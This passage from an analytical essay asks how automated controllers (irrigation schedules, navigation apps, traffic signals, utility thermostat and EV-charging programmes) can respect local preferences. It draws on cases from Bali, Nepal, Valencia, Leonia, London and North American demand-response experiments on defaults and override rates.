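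Lansing's team found similar proportions in satellite images of six rice-growing regions, where colour shows which fields are flooded, growing, ready for harvest or drained. The model matches the images impressively, but only when its formula weights water stress about 20 times as heavily as pest stress, a ratio the team identified by comparing the model with the images. The team also acknowledges that power laws can have many causes. The images make the explanation more plausible, but they don't show that farmers reached their schedules by copying each other.

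### What the critics dispute

Several anthropologists and historians have objected to Lansing's account, which describes irrigation as the business of farmers and commoner priests. Hauser-Schäublin, in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (2012), and the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt argue that lords and dynasties were involved in managing it. Hauser-Schäublin also doubts that the 900-year-old word "subak" shows that the institution has kept the same form for that long.

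The anthropologist Andrew Vayda raised a second objection, about the pests. He argued that Lansing had ruled out other explanations from the start, and that the two insects that did the most damage after the Green Revolution, the green leafhopper and the brown planthopper, had been much less of a threat in earlier times. The third objection is that Lansing read his historical sources selectively to fit the theory, and Hauser-Schäublin complains that he never answered it.

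Vayda's point has some force because the programme changed several things at once. Farmers planted more often and stopped coordinating, but they also grew varieties more vulnerable to pests and sprayed chemicals that killed the insects' predators. No region of Bali received only one of these changes, so the collapse alone cannot show how much damage each one did. Lansing's side has accepted that pesticides killed predators, but answered that surveys in Balinese fields in the 1990s had found significantly fewer pests of every kind where subaks rested their fields together. The recovery after farmers resumed synchronised planting also suggests that the schedule mattered, although farmers and officials may have changed other practices in the same years.

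As evidence that farmers controlled the water, Lansing and colleagues cite royal inscriptions from the ninth to the fourteenth century that left its management to villagers, and a colonial engineer who recorded farmers deciding water turns at monthly meetings. Brooks and colleagues treat both accounts of the system's origin as possible. The dispute makes no difference to a controller that maximises rice, because the fallow weeks starve planthoppers whoever ordered them. It would matter a great deal if the fallow lowered the harvest and its defenders said that the community had chosen it, because a schedule that a lord imposed would have a much weaker claim to be preserved.

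### The goddess and the planthopper

Leaving the fields fallow kept pests down. Planners overlooked this benefit and counted only the crop that farmers could have planted. When Lansing and Kremer included pests in a model, the temple schedule was the best of the seven schedules they tested, so a controller that maximises rice would keep it.

This limits what the Balinese case can show. It is often used, fairly, as a warning to outside experts, but the farmers did not have to ask anyone to accept less rice for the sake of their customs. Suppose the fallow had reduced the harvest by 5%, even after accounting for every pest. The farmers might still have wanted it out of devotion to the goddess of the lake. Planners would then have needed a reason to respect that wish that did not depend on yields, and the failures of the 1980s would not have given them one. Someone who defends every local custom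 by predicting a hidden benefit will have no defence left when careful measurement finds none.

The reason farmers gave for the temple system also differed from what it did. Eco-Business's *Bali's water temple priests guide a sustainable rice production system* describes a belief that water will stop flowing and rice will stop growing if people neglect the goddesses of the lake and of rice. Lansing and Puranam doubt that any single farmer or priest would have offered the ecologists' analysis of the whole system. They add that planners would probably not have taken that analysis seriously if it had been expressed in religious language.

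The farmers knew what they were doing. They discussed pests and water at their meetings and adjusted their schedules to both. They may have lacked an account of how thousands of such decisions fitted together across a watershed. If an engineer had asked only why they held ceremonies, the farmers would have talked about the goddess, but they would probably have mentioned rats if asked what went wrong when a neighbour planted late.

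The temples are a harder case than the schedule. Brooks and colleagues note that offerings and temple upkeep take a lot of time and are a heavy financial burden on households. The 2017 model produces a good schedule without any temples, and by 1994 Lansing was working with Apple programmers and Indonesian officials on software to help farmers fit new rice varieties into the old system. If a program can supply the dates, the offerings may look like an expense with no return. They may still have a hidden function, because shared ritual can make people less likely to cheat and reduce the need for policing. But the expense might exceed that benefit, and farmers might go on paying the difference out of devotion, which would make it a chosen inefficiency.

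A practice can change and still serve its function. *Adaptive irrigation management by Balinese farmers reduces greenhouse gas emissions*, by Lansing, Kremer and colleagues, reports a test of a new method in which farmers flood their fields intermittently and adjust as they go. In a 2023 follow-up, this method gave higher yields than keeping the fields uniformly flooded. The change was easier to introduce because the subaks could govern themselves.

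### Temporary dams in Nepal

Many irrigation systems in Nepal begin at a dam of mud, stones and wood that farmers must repair or rebuild every year. An engineer would naturally want to replace it with a permanent concrete and steel structure for taking water from the river. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared 231 Nepalese systems, 183 managed by farmers and 48 by government agencies. Ostrom reports in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that 53% of the farmer-managed systems delivered adequate water predictably to the fields at the far end of the canal. Only 11% of the agency-managed systems did, although most had steel gates and other modern equipment.

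Farmer-managed systems also tended to be better maintained for their type and to support more crops a year. The political scientist Wai Fung Lam compared the two groups on indices of farm productivity, water delivery and physical condition. Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* reports that farmer-managed systems did significantly better on all three. Their users obeyed the rules more often and trusted each other more.

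Ostrom's explanation starts with the yearly repairs. Suppose a mud dam takes 300 days of work each spring, and the farmers near it can supply only 180. They need another 120 days from people at the far end, who have little reason to come unless water reaches their fields. If a concrete dam cuts the work to 30 days a year, the farmers near it no longer need that help, so they can water their own land thoroughly and pass on whatever is left. The far end gets less water, and the system's total production falls.

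The research is observational, and agencies may have built on sites that were difficult in ways the data did not record. Ostrom's team did add small government systems and large farmer-run ones so that size would not explain the result. The difference persisted when they controlled for slope and other physical features. Farmer-managed systems also varied a lot. Shivakoti, Ostrom and colleagues (2000), in *Institutional opportunities and constraints in the performance of farmer-managed irrigation systems*, found better results where farmers had effective fines, social sanctions and local monitors. Ostrom warned against smugness because some farmer-run systems had failed completely.

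At Chiregad, in the Dang district, a US-funded project built permanent headworks and cement-lined canals in an area that five farmer-managed systems had irrigated. The irrigation department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the five systems' water managers. All five villages had received adequate water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

Systems with fully lined canals still did well, because less water leaked away before it reached the far end. Ostrom thought that permanent headworks could work too if engineers found out who already had rights to the water and built on the farmers' own organisation. Annual repairs are hard work that few people would choose for its own sake. Downstream farmers need the bargaining power that the repairs give them, and a guaranteed share of water could replace it. An automatic gate could deliver that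 share every day if someone programmed it in as a constraint.

### Fertiliser in the water in Valencia

Automation has led to a different kind of conflict in the citrus-growing region around Valencia, Spain. Growers there belong to irrigation communities, associations that manage a shared water supply. Over three decades, many of these communities replaced open channels with drip irrigation, which pipes water to each tree. *Institutional and management implications of drip irrigation introduction in collective irrigation systems* examined three such systems and found that drip irrigation and automation had centralised decisions in all three.

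Many communities also began to add fertiliser to the water at a central point, so that every member received the same mixture. *Centralized fertigation and citrus organic farming* (Poblador and Sanchis-Ibor, 2022) reports technicians' estimates that this cuts the cost of fertilising by two-thirds. The regional government encouraged the practice by requiring it for preferential access to modernisation subsidies. The system saves conventional orange growers money and work, but organic growers cannot use the standard fertiliser, and it may not suit other crops.

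Poblador and Sanchis-Ibor interviewed farmers and managers in five irrigation communities and held a workshop with organic producers and officials. They found two remedies in use. Some communities let organic growers connect to separate pipes at their own expense. Others alternate fertilised and clean water, which slightly shortens the time when conventional growers can irrigate. Organic growers in those communities still cannot be sure the clean water is free of residue from the pipes, because nobody tests it.

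The managers in Valencia already know what organic growers want and roughly what it costs to provide, so more data would not settle this dispute, though it would have helped the planners in Bali. The organic growers' position is therefore closer to District B's than the Balinese farmers' was. But District B's residents broadly agreed on their crossing time, whereas in Valencia most of the community chose the fertiliser and a minority is asking for an exception.

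It is unclear under Spanish law who is right. The 1985 Water Law covers rights to water and its distribution, but its drafters did not consider whether an association could add fertiliser. The law could mean that members are entitled to the water as it comes from the source, or that a majority vote in the association's assembly binds everyone. A court could decide, but the affected growers do not want to risk the economic and social consequences of suing their neighbours, some of whom have already ostracised farmers for complaining.

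## Traffic: streets that residents keep slow

Valencia's organic growers belong to the same associations as the neighbours who outvoted them, but people who want a quiet street and the drivers who want to use it often live in different towns and vote for different councils. Navigation apps have worsened this conflict by showing drivers shortcuts that only locals used to know.

### How an app finds a quiet street

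A navigation app such as Waze or Google Maps estimates how long each route will take and recommends the quickest. It only gives advice, so it isn't strictly a controller, but when enough drivers follow that advice, it redistributes traffic much as a controller would.

Suppose 2,000 drivers head for a bridge in one rush hour. The main road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. A residential street takes 15 minutes, plus one for every 20 cars. If only 40 local drivers know about the street, they take 17 minutes and everyone else takes almost 30. Once an app shows the street to everyone, drivers switch until both routes take the same time, 27.5 minutes, with 250 cars on the street. The average driver saves less than two minutes, and the street has more than six times as much traffic.

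A planner who minimised the total travel time of all 2,000 drivers would send about 290 of them down the street, even more than would take it by choice. Neither the planner nor the drivers account for noise, danger or blocked driveways, so selfish driving is not the main problem here.

Before the app, the street was quiet only because most drivers didn't know about it. The residents may have valued the quiet, but they had never had to choose it, and they probably didn't know that other people were taking slower routes as a result. The quiet was therefore not yet a chosen inefficiency, and no sign or ordinance recorded it.

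### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York. Drivers had used the town as a detour for decades, but WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that navigation apps had begun steering thousands of cars a day through it. *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018) reports that some residents could not get out of their driveways. The police chief, who had 18 officers, said a larger force would have handled the problem differently.

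Leonia's town council adopted the first of several ordinances on 4 December 2017. The closures began in January and applied to 60 streets during rush hours. In *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, the trial judge, Bariso (2018), describes the streets as closed to non-residents unless they were travelling to or from a place in Leonia. The penalty was $200 or up to 15 days in jail.

*Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reported that April that the streets had become calmer, but some people thought the town had gone too far. Small businesses said they were losing customers, and Leonia had already replaced its signs with friendlier ones in February. The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that the town had never enforced the rule. CBS News reported that navigation apps were showing the streets as off-limits to non-locals. The signs and the altered maps were therefore probably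 the main reasons the streets became calmer.

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove through Leonia every working day, sued the town on 30 January. The state's transportation department joined the case in June. On 30 August the judge struck down the ordinances because Leonia did not have the transportation commissioner's approval. Any local traffic rule that affects a state road needs that approval, and the ordinances closed side streets along Grand Avenue, a state highway. Leonia had to remove the signs and tell the app companies that the streets were open.

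The town passed revised ordinances in September and asked the judge to reconsider or suspend the ruling. Bariso refused in October, adding that New Jersey law gives towns no power to create "no through" streets. The judge also reasoned that residents merely had to set out "a few minutes earlier", while the many drivers who passed through Leonia would suffer more if the closures stayed. Leonia's lawyers had not described any other harm, so the judge had little else to weigh. But if courts compare only delays, a small town will nearly always lose to the many drivers using a major bridge.

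The commissioner rejected the revised ordinances in October 2020, and the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). State law required the commissioner to consider whether the ordinances served safety and "the expedition of traffic on the public highways". That test is close to a traffic controller's objective and does not include keeping streets quiet.

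Leonia had also prepared its case badly. It relied on a traffic study from 1998 and did not supply the engineer's certificate that the law requires. A more serious problem was that, according to the state's own counts, drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge were not the cause of Leonia's rush-hour traffic. The court gave no figures and deferred to the department's expertise, so its ruling is weak evidence about the apps' effect. Still, the counts are hard to reconcile with the fact that the streets were calmer in April 2018. Perhaps many of the drivers were like Rosa, who was crossing Leonia to get home to Edgewater, not to reach New York.

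Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, wondered from the start why Leonia chose a ban. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), she suggests using diverters, narrower streets and one-way rules to make the route so slow that apps stop considering it. These changes would express the residents' wish as travel time, which the app does measure. In the example above, slowing the residential street by about 13 minutes would bring it back to 40 cars, but residents who drove along it would lose the same 13 minutes.

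### London's crossings that stay green for pedestrians

A traffic signal, too, can respond only to what it detects. Pedestrians' waiting time doesn't count toward total vehicle delay, so the controller can't reduce that total by opening a crossing before somebody presses the button. The button often registers only that somebody is waiting, so a class of 30 children registers the same as one adult.

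One remedy is better detection. Streetsblog's *New traffic signals in London will give pedestrians the green light* (2018) describes signals that count the people waiting and adjust their timing to match. Transport for London, which runs the city's signals, also tried reversing the default at crossings between junctions, so that the light stays green for pedestrians until a vehicle approaches, rather than green for vehicles until a pedestrian presses the button.

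The reversal makes it essential to detect vehicles. Each lane has a detector some distance before the crossing, so the signal can often change before a car arrives, and another at the stop line in case the first misses it. Pedestrians see a countdown before their green ends, and the safety pause before vehicles move is the same as at any other crossing.

Transport for London switched on 18 of these crossings in May and June 2021 and published the results in *Green Person Authority* (2021). Pedestrians gained an average of 56 minutes of green per crossing between 7am and 7pm, and those using a crossing saved a combined 1.3 hours of waiting a day. Their compliance with the signal improved by 13%, as expected when the light is green more often. Journey times rose by at most 9 seconds for buses and 11 seconds for general traffic, and general traffic was 0.1 seconds faster on average. The trial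 compared the same places before and after the change, while traffic was recovering from COVID restrictions, so differences of a few seconds mean little.

If drivers lost almost nothing, the old default was mostly waste, because it kept pedestrians waiting at a red light when no cars were coming. The reversed default removes that waste, but it does much less where pedestrians and drivers compete for time. Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in the 12 hours gained 60 to 120 minutes of pedestrian green, while busier ones gained 10 to 35 minutes.

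Transport for London also tested a feature that would have delayed drivers more. At some crossings, the signal returned to pedestrian green once vehicles had had a green light for a set maximum time, even if more were coming. Red-light running at these crossings rose significantly in five of the survey periods. The trial report suggests that drivers thought the signal was faulty or would not accept the wait, and engineers switched the feature off everywhere. They also switched off the reversed default at Bishopsgate, a street with very heavy cycle traffic, after more cyclists ran the red light there. Better detection of cyclists was listed as further work.

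Designing and installing the trial crossings cost £554,000. *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings* (Ames, 2025) reports that Transport for London was still adding more in March 2025.

### Signals that make drivers wait on purpose

Some American cities go further and use red lights to slow drivers down. In a method called "rest in red", a signal stays red until a vehicle approaches. A controller that minimises delay would instead keep a main road green when it is empty at night, since this would delay no one.

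*Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (McMurray, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a newer version in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Portland, Oregon. Sensors measure the speed of each approaching car. Drivers at or below the limit get a much earlier green, while those who speed have to stop. Albuquerque uses the system on Lead and Coal avenues, two one-way streets through a residential area, and credits it with a large drop in crashes and injuries. Portland runs it late at night on Southeast Powell Boulevard, where the average speed at the first junction tested fell from 39 miles per hour to 30, the legal limit.

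The strongest crash figure comes from North Carolina, where a 2023 study of five roads found 43% fewer crashes after the state introduced rest in red around the clock. Those signals had no speed sensors, so the result does not directly test the newer version that uses them. Five roads is also a small sample, and if officials chose those roads after unusually bad years, crashes would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

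Albuquerque's result is harder to interpret because the city installed three speed cameras nearby. The city's *Lead and Coal Corridor Safety Alternatives Survey* notes that it also coordinated the signals for traffic moving at 30 miles per hour. David Hurwitz, who leads the evaluation in Portland, told McMurray that researchers still need to check whether more drivers are running red lights. Jay Beeber of the National Motorists Association doubts that drivers will work out why they have to stop. Speeds fell in Portland, which suggests that some do, at least on one road late at night.

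A mile takes 92 seconds at 39 miles per hour and 120 seconds at 30. A controller that minimised travel time would count the extra 28 seconds as a loss, although drivers could save them only by speeding. If its designers added crashes to the objective, preventing them would count in favour of keeping the red lights. The objective would still leave out residents' sleep. Isaac Romero, who lives on the Albuquerque corridor, used to wake at night to the sound of drivers racing one another.

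Careful drivers also have to stop. Romero says that one speeding car can turn the light red for everybody around it. The city surveys residents about which further safety measures they want, and their answers would be better evidence of a community's choice than the signal settings are. But the survey leaves out most people who only drive through.

### Whether quiet streets are a local matter

Leonia's decision to close its streets concerned outsiders as well as residents, because its ordinance applied to outsiders by design. New Jersey law also requires a town to notify its neighbours before it adopts a traffic rule that affects their roads. How much outsiders lose depends mainly on where the displaced traffic goes.

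The best evidence comes from London's low-traffic neighbourhoods, where councils use bollards, planters or cameras to stop motor vehicles from cutting through residential streets, while leaving every home reachable by car. Opponents say the traffic simply moves to the boundary roads. Thomas and Aldred (2023) tested this in *Changes in motor traffic in London's Low Traffic Neighbourhoods and boundary roads*. They used council traffic counts for 46 schemes introduced between May 2020 and May 2021, from 412 points inside the schemes and 175 on boundary roads.

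Because the pandemic was changing traffic everywhere, they estimated what each count would have been without a scheme:

expected traffic = earlier count × (area's traffic level after ÷ area's traffic level before)

If a street had 1,000 vehicles a day and traffic in that part of London fell by 10%, the expected count would be 900. This was then compared with the actual count.

| Average vehicles a day | Before | Expected after | Actual after | Difference from expected, as share of the earlier count |
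|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets inside the schemes | 1,780 | 1,745 | 930 | −45.8% |
| Boundary roads | 11,706 | 11,429 | 11,505 | +0.7% |

The median boundary road had 4.2% more traffic than expected, a less reassuring but still small increase. Inside the schemes, the number of counting points with more than 1,000 vehicles a day fell from 241 to 139. British planners often assume that people can comfortably walk in the road when traffic is below that level.

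If most of the displaced traffic had moved to the nearest main road, boundary counts should have risen much more. Some trips apparently disappeared, which Thomas and Aldred attribute to changes such as people walking or cycling instead. Earlier studies they cite found that residents of such neighbourhoods owned fewer cars and drove less. A Barcelona study they cite found almost the same small average increase on neighbouring streets.

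Results varied a lot around the averages. Traffic rose at 92 of the 175 boundary points and fell at the other 83. Secondary main roads did worse than average, with a median 6.4% above expectation, but there were only 33 of them and roadworks in central London may have affected the result. Some boroughs published no usable counts, and their results may have been worse.

Smaller studies with control areas disagree. *Evaluation of low traffic neighbourhood (LTN) impacts on NO2 and traffic* examined three schemes in Islington and found that traffic and air pollution improved, even on the boundary roads. *Evaluating the impact of low traffic neighbourhoods* compared three neighbourhoods in Southwark with similar areas that had no street changes. Traffic on the boundary roads stayed level with one exception, where it rose on weekdays and at peak hours, according to a review by Verlinghieri, Larrington-Spencer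 and colleagues (2025) in *Can mixed-methods help us better understand congestion*.

Traffic counts are also not enough to settle an argument about queues, because on a road already close to capacity, a few per cent more vehicles can cause a much longer wait. Verlinghieri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured congestion on boundary roads rather than just traffic volume. They compared measured journey times around one Inner London scheme with residents' accounts in interviews and found that the two differed. They attribute this partly to what residents could see from where they lived and partly to how public debate had framed the issue. Residents can be wrong about the cause of a queue, but a London-wide average doesn't show whether their own road has got worse.

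Outsiders may benefit too. In *Removing Through-traffic on Minor Roads Reduces Road Danger at Junctions*, Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues (2025) used police casualty records and found less danger where the filtered streets meet major roads.

Keeping a street quiet affects people elsewhere, but the burden on them is often smaller than opponents expect. London's results may not carry over to a place like Leonia, because many trips in London are short enough to walk or cycle, whereas a commuter who needs to cross the Hudson has few alternatives to a bridge. Closing one route to the bridge therefore probably diverts more cars onto other streets than it takes off the road. It remains an open question whether anyone should compensate the people on those streets.

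### What official records can and cannot tell a controller

Software can easily preserve some of these local differences because someone has already made them rules. Others have only a partial record or none.

| Local difference | What software can read | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Street closed to through traffic | The closure, its hours and its exemptions | Why residents wanted it |
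| Street with a low speed limit | The limit | Whether residents would accept extra red lights to make drivers obey it |
| Crossing that is green for pedestrians by default | The setting in the signal's software | Whether the city would keep it if traffic grew |
| Street that was quiet because few drivers knew it | Nothing, unless traffic counts exist | Whether anyone valued the quiet |

A rule also has to suit the software that applies it. A navigation app has the driver's destination, so it can route commuters around a street while still directing visitors to homes on it. A traffic signal detects only that a car is there, so it can't distinguish commuters from visitors. A low speed limit can also fail to keep through traffic away. If an app estimates travel times from how fast people actually drive, a street where everyone speeds will look like a good shortcut.

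Formal records can also disappear while the preference behind them remains. Leonia's council wanted its streets closed to commuters from 2017 until at least 2022, when it lost its appeal. The apps could follow that preference only while the ordinance was in force and the map reflected it. After the court's order in August 2018, an accurate map had to show the 60 streets as open, with no sign that anyone in Leonia had objected.

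## Electricity: what an opt-out shows about consent

Power companies that adjust their customers' thermostats and car chargers know who joined a programme, who left it and who reversed a particular adjustment. This is a much better record of people's objections than a street map provides. But a customer who didn't object hasn't necessarily agreed, because in experiments similar customers appear to accept or reject the same adjustment depending on what happens when they do nothing.

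### From a price to a thermostat

Demand response means reducing or shifting electricity use when supply is short. A power company can ask customers to use less, charge them more at busy times, or turn their equipment down remotely. Supply and use have to match at every moment. On a hot evening, turning down thousands of air conditioners slightly can be cheaper than running another power station for a few hours.

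*Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, describes a test of automated thermostat control in 63 Californian households. A server publishes the next day's hourly electricity prices. Software picks out the most expensive two to four hours and sends a schedule to the thermostat manufacturer's computers, which pass instructions to each thermostat over the internet. During those hours the thermostat raises its target temperature, often by 3°F (1.7°C), so the air conditioner runs less. On some days it first cools the house more than usual (precooling).

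Customers opt in by joining a programme that would not otherwise apply to them. They opt out by refusing a whole event or by leaving a programme that applies by default. A customer who overrides one adjustment, for instance by turning the thermostat back down on a hot afternoon, stays enrolled. The industry often calls overrides opt-outs too.

### The day Xcel locked the thermostats

On 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver reached the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), and an unexpected outage in Pueblo left the power company Xcel Energy short of supply. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers, all of whom had joined the Colorado AC Rewards programme, lost control of their thermostats for hours. Some reported temperatures at home as high as 88°F (31°C).

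Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). He had always been able to override similar messages before. Xcel had never blocked overrides in the programme's six years, and Talarico said he had no idea it could.

Customers received a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year after that. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, called the programme voluntary and said customers had agreed to give up some control to save money and energy and make the system more reliable. If each home reduced its use by 0.54 kilowatts, the average that Bourg and colleagues give for earlier Californian programmes, 22,000 homes would have freed about 12 megawatts.

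Romine's defence has some force. People can bind themselves in advance, and an emergency programme is not much use if every member can leave it during the emergency. Someone who takes $25 a year in return for a rare lockout has little to complain about, provided they knew it was part of the bargain. Talarico disputed that members knew this. Six years of working overrides had given them good reason to think the final decision was theirs, whatever the terms said.

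Enrolment also binds people who never enrolled, since one account holder signs up and everyone in the home lives with the temperature. Even a fully informed member has only given the company permission to act. The company can't tell from that permission whether the member wants a particular adjustment on a particular afternoon, but it can learn this from whether the member overrides it. During the lockout nobody could override, so the compliance of 22,000 thermostats was not evidence of what people wanted. An emergency might justify a lock without anyone's consent, but that isn't the defence Romine gave.

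### An experiment that changed the default

In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when customers can always override. They worked with a large Canadian power company. From the roughly 9,000 households that had downloaded the company's app, they selected 1,661 homeowners with at least one suitable device, such as an electric water heater, electric baseboard heating or a fast car charger. They randomly assigned these households to five groups, and 968 took part.

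| Group | Households | What happened during an event | Change in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 242 | The household had to turn devices down by hand | −5.3% |
| Tech | 184 | The household could turn devices down from the app | −4.8% |
| Central | 177 | The company turned devices down unless the household pressed a button | −26.3% |
| Info | 177 | No events, but the household could see its electricity use in real time | Comparison only |
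| Control | 188 | No events and no real-time information | Comparison only |

The experiment ran for 17 months from February 2022. Events took place about three times a month and lasted three hours on a weekday morning or evening. Each household had its own random schedule, so the researchers could compare its electricity use during an event with its own use at other times and with the use of households that had no event then. Notifications arrived 21 hours and two hours beforehand. A household normally earned one Canadian dollar for cutting its use by 10%, two for 30% and three for 50%. On some evenings the reward for a 50% cut doubled to six dollars.

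The Tech and Central groups had the same equipment, information and rewards, but differed in what happened if nobody touched the app. The Central group reduced its electricity use more than five times as much as the Tech group. When an event affected one of their devices, Central households overrode the company only 4% of the time. The Tech group did no better than the Manual group, even though its members could turn down the heating remotely.

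If the power company had run only the Central programme, it could have taken the 4% override rate as evidence that customers were happy for it to turn their devices down. If it had run only the Tech programme, it could have concluded that hardly anyone wanted to turn them down, even for money. Random assignment should have put similar people in both groups, so these conclusions can't both be right. A customer who does nothing is counted as agreeing under central control but as refusing under customer control.

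Households could decline the invitation, but differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the fivefold gap in the results. Participation rates were similar, at 42% of households invited to the Central programme and 48% of those invited to Tech, and some of the rest dropped out because the equipment could not be installed. The two groups also had similar observable characteristics.

### Why so many people do nothing

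Bailey and colleagues attribute the gap to effort and attention. A few dollars may not be worth the trouble of noticing an event and responding to it. Tech and Manual households cut their use by about 6% on event days when they opened the app and about 2% on those when they didn't. The Central group cut its use by 22% without opening it. Doubling the top reward made no measurable difference, although the reward for a 30% cut rose by only one dollar. In a survey at the end, households that said events were always worth their time had made larger cuts, while those with the highest incomes had made smaller ones.

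This explanation has an awkward consequence. If a small effort stops people from earning money they would like to have, it can also stop them from objecting to something they dislike. A simple model of the decision shows when each happens:

- Under customer control, a household reduces its use if discomfort < reward − effort.
- Under central control, a household overrides the company if discomfort > reward + effort.

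Suppose the reward is $2 and people would pay $1.50 to avoid the bother of using the app. A household that controls its own devices will turn them down only if avoiding the discomfort is worth less than 50 cents to it. If the company controls the devices, the household will override the company only if avoiding the discomfort is worth more than $3.50. Households in between do nothing under either system. Under company control, a household that would pay $3 to avoid the discomfort loses a dollar's worth of well-being at every event, but the company counts it as satisfied.

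Effort may not be the whole explanation. Some Central households may have seen the company's setting as advice, or felt they should keep a bargain they had made. Either motive would also make a low override rate a poor guide to how much people liked the adjustment.

### Sacramento's passive majority

Defaults also affect which programmes people join. Between 2011 and 2013, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public power company in California, tested electricity prices that rose at busy times. *Long-Term Effects of Time-of-Day Pricing Experiments*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the random assignment of about 174,000 households. The company invited some to join a new price plan, told others they were already enrolled but could leave, and kept a third group on its usual prices.

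Customers could leave the plan with just a phone call or a visit to a website, according to *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, an early version of the paper. In the published version, *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (2021), Meredith Fowlie and her colleagues report that more than 70% of customers were passive, meaning they would not have opted in but did not opt out either. The company could have reported that most customers had turned the plan down or that most had accepted it, depending on the default it chose.

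The passive customers still cut their electricity use when prices were high, so many of them had evidently noticed the plan. That makes their acceptance more meaningful than if they had never opened the letter. But their response to the prices doesn't show that they favoured the plan, just as driving less when petrol prices rise doesn't show support for expensive petrol.

### Managed car charging

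Many electric cars stay plugged in overnight for longer than they need to charge, so software can shift charging to cheaper hours. *AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) tested a tariff that lets an AI system do this. Household electricity use at peak times fell by 42%, and drivers rarely overrode the system. *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills* (Evison, 2025) reports that more than half of the households in the British trial never overrode it, and that 85% of those who switched to the tariff kept it for the full 12 months.

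Here a low override rate may well mean that people were satisfied. Drivers tell the system how full the battery should be and when they plan to leave. The system treats these as constraints and optimises the rest. If the car is ready on time, it makes little difference to drivers whether it charged at eleven or at three.

The people who join such programmes are unusual, however. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, ran an experiment with 12,174 households in San Mateo County, California, that the local electricity supplier believed owned an electric car. Only 1.0% of households enrolled in managed charging when offered no monthly payment. An offer of $40 a month raised this to 4.6%. About 20% of those who enrolled never let the software manage a charge, but still collected any monthly payment they had been offered. According to Burlig and colleagues,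 the trial by Metcalfe's team had similarly low enrolment, so the drivers who seldom overrode the AI in that trial were probably a small, willing minority.

Burlig and colleagues see a strong preference for control in these results, and suggest that people may also dislike sharing data about their cars. But most of the people who didn't enrol had just not acted on an email. Another group was invited only to share data, with no outside control of charging, and about 2% joined. Adding outside control therefore roughly halved an already tiny enrolment rate. This is some evidence of reluctance, but it doesn't show that the other 95% refused $480 a year on principle. Doing nothing is weak evidence of refusal in California, just as it is weak evidence of consent in Canada.

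Sometimes customers cannot object to an event because they don't know about it. In a British trial in 2025, drivers earned rewards for keeping their cars plugged in, but the organisers did not tell them when an event was happening. The trial did not change charging schedules that drivers had already set, so they had little reason to mind. *CrowdFlex Availability Summer Trial 2025* (2025), a survey report from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that 80% of the 6,923 respondents had a favourable experience, although nearly a fifth were losing interest. The survey gives some idea of what these drivers thought of the trial, whereas a count of overrides would not, because they never noticed the events.

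### Why people override

The most obvious reason for overrides is discomfort. In the Canadian experiment, thermostats accounted for 90% of the overrides, probably because people feel a cold room sooner than they notice that a water heater has been off for three hours. In California, Bourg and colleagues found slightly more overrides on days with precooling, which the industry often recommends to keep customers comfortable. Interviewees said they noticed the heat more after the house had been especially cool.

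*Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) lists other motives, including control over spending and the timing of activities at home, and a general wish for autonomy. How a company exercises control can also matter. In one of the Californian tests, the software changed the target temperature every hour and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat followed every instruction on any test day, and the research team had to leave that season out of its estimates of energy savings.

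People also override settings that they chose themselves. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) gave free smart thermostats to some of the 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for an experiment, chosen at random. Engineering models predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Over 18 months, electricity use fell by an estimated 0.09% and gas use rose by an estimated 1.70%, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

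Households with the new thermostats overrode their own schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually to a setting that used more energy. Brandon and colleagues blame these overrides for the missing savings. Households that chose efficient settings saved about as much as the engineers had predicted, but they may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the overrides were the cause.

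People may have overridden these schedules because they came home early or felt cold. They were not protesting outside control, since no power company had imposed the schedules. If a controller treated each override as a considered preference, it would keep rewriting the schedule to suit whoever last touched the thermostat, but if it ignored overrides, it would enforce a plan that the household no longer wanted.

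### What an override rate measures

An override requires someone to notice an adjustment, know that they can reverse it, and dislike it enough to make the effort. The override rate therefore depends on notifications and app design as well as on what people want. Lee-Babineaux and Korb, in *Fragmented, Not Broken*, interviewed 19 American homeowners who had each joined at least two energy programmes. The homeowners were often unsure whether the power company, the device manufacturer or they themselves had made an adjustment, and people can't meaningfully object to a company's decision if they think it was their own.

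Published override rates also measure different things. Canada's 4% is a share of device adjustments, while a widely quoted American figure from 2017, up to 30%, is the share of households that override during events. The two figures can be compatible, because if every household had a 4% chance of overriding at each event, 31% would have done so at least once after nine events.

Bourg and colleagues report that power companies remove participants who frequently override. Removing them lowers the override rate even if nobody becomes happier with the programme. For example, if 90 households override 2% of events and another ten override 50%, the overall rate is 6.8%. Removing those ten lowers it to 2%.

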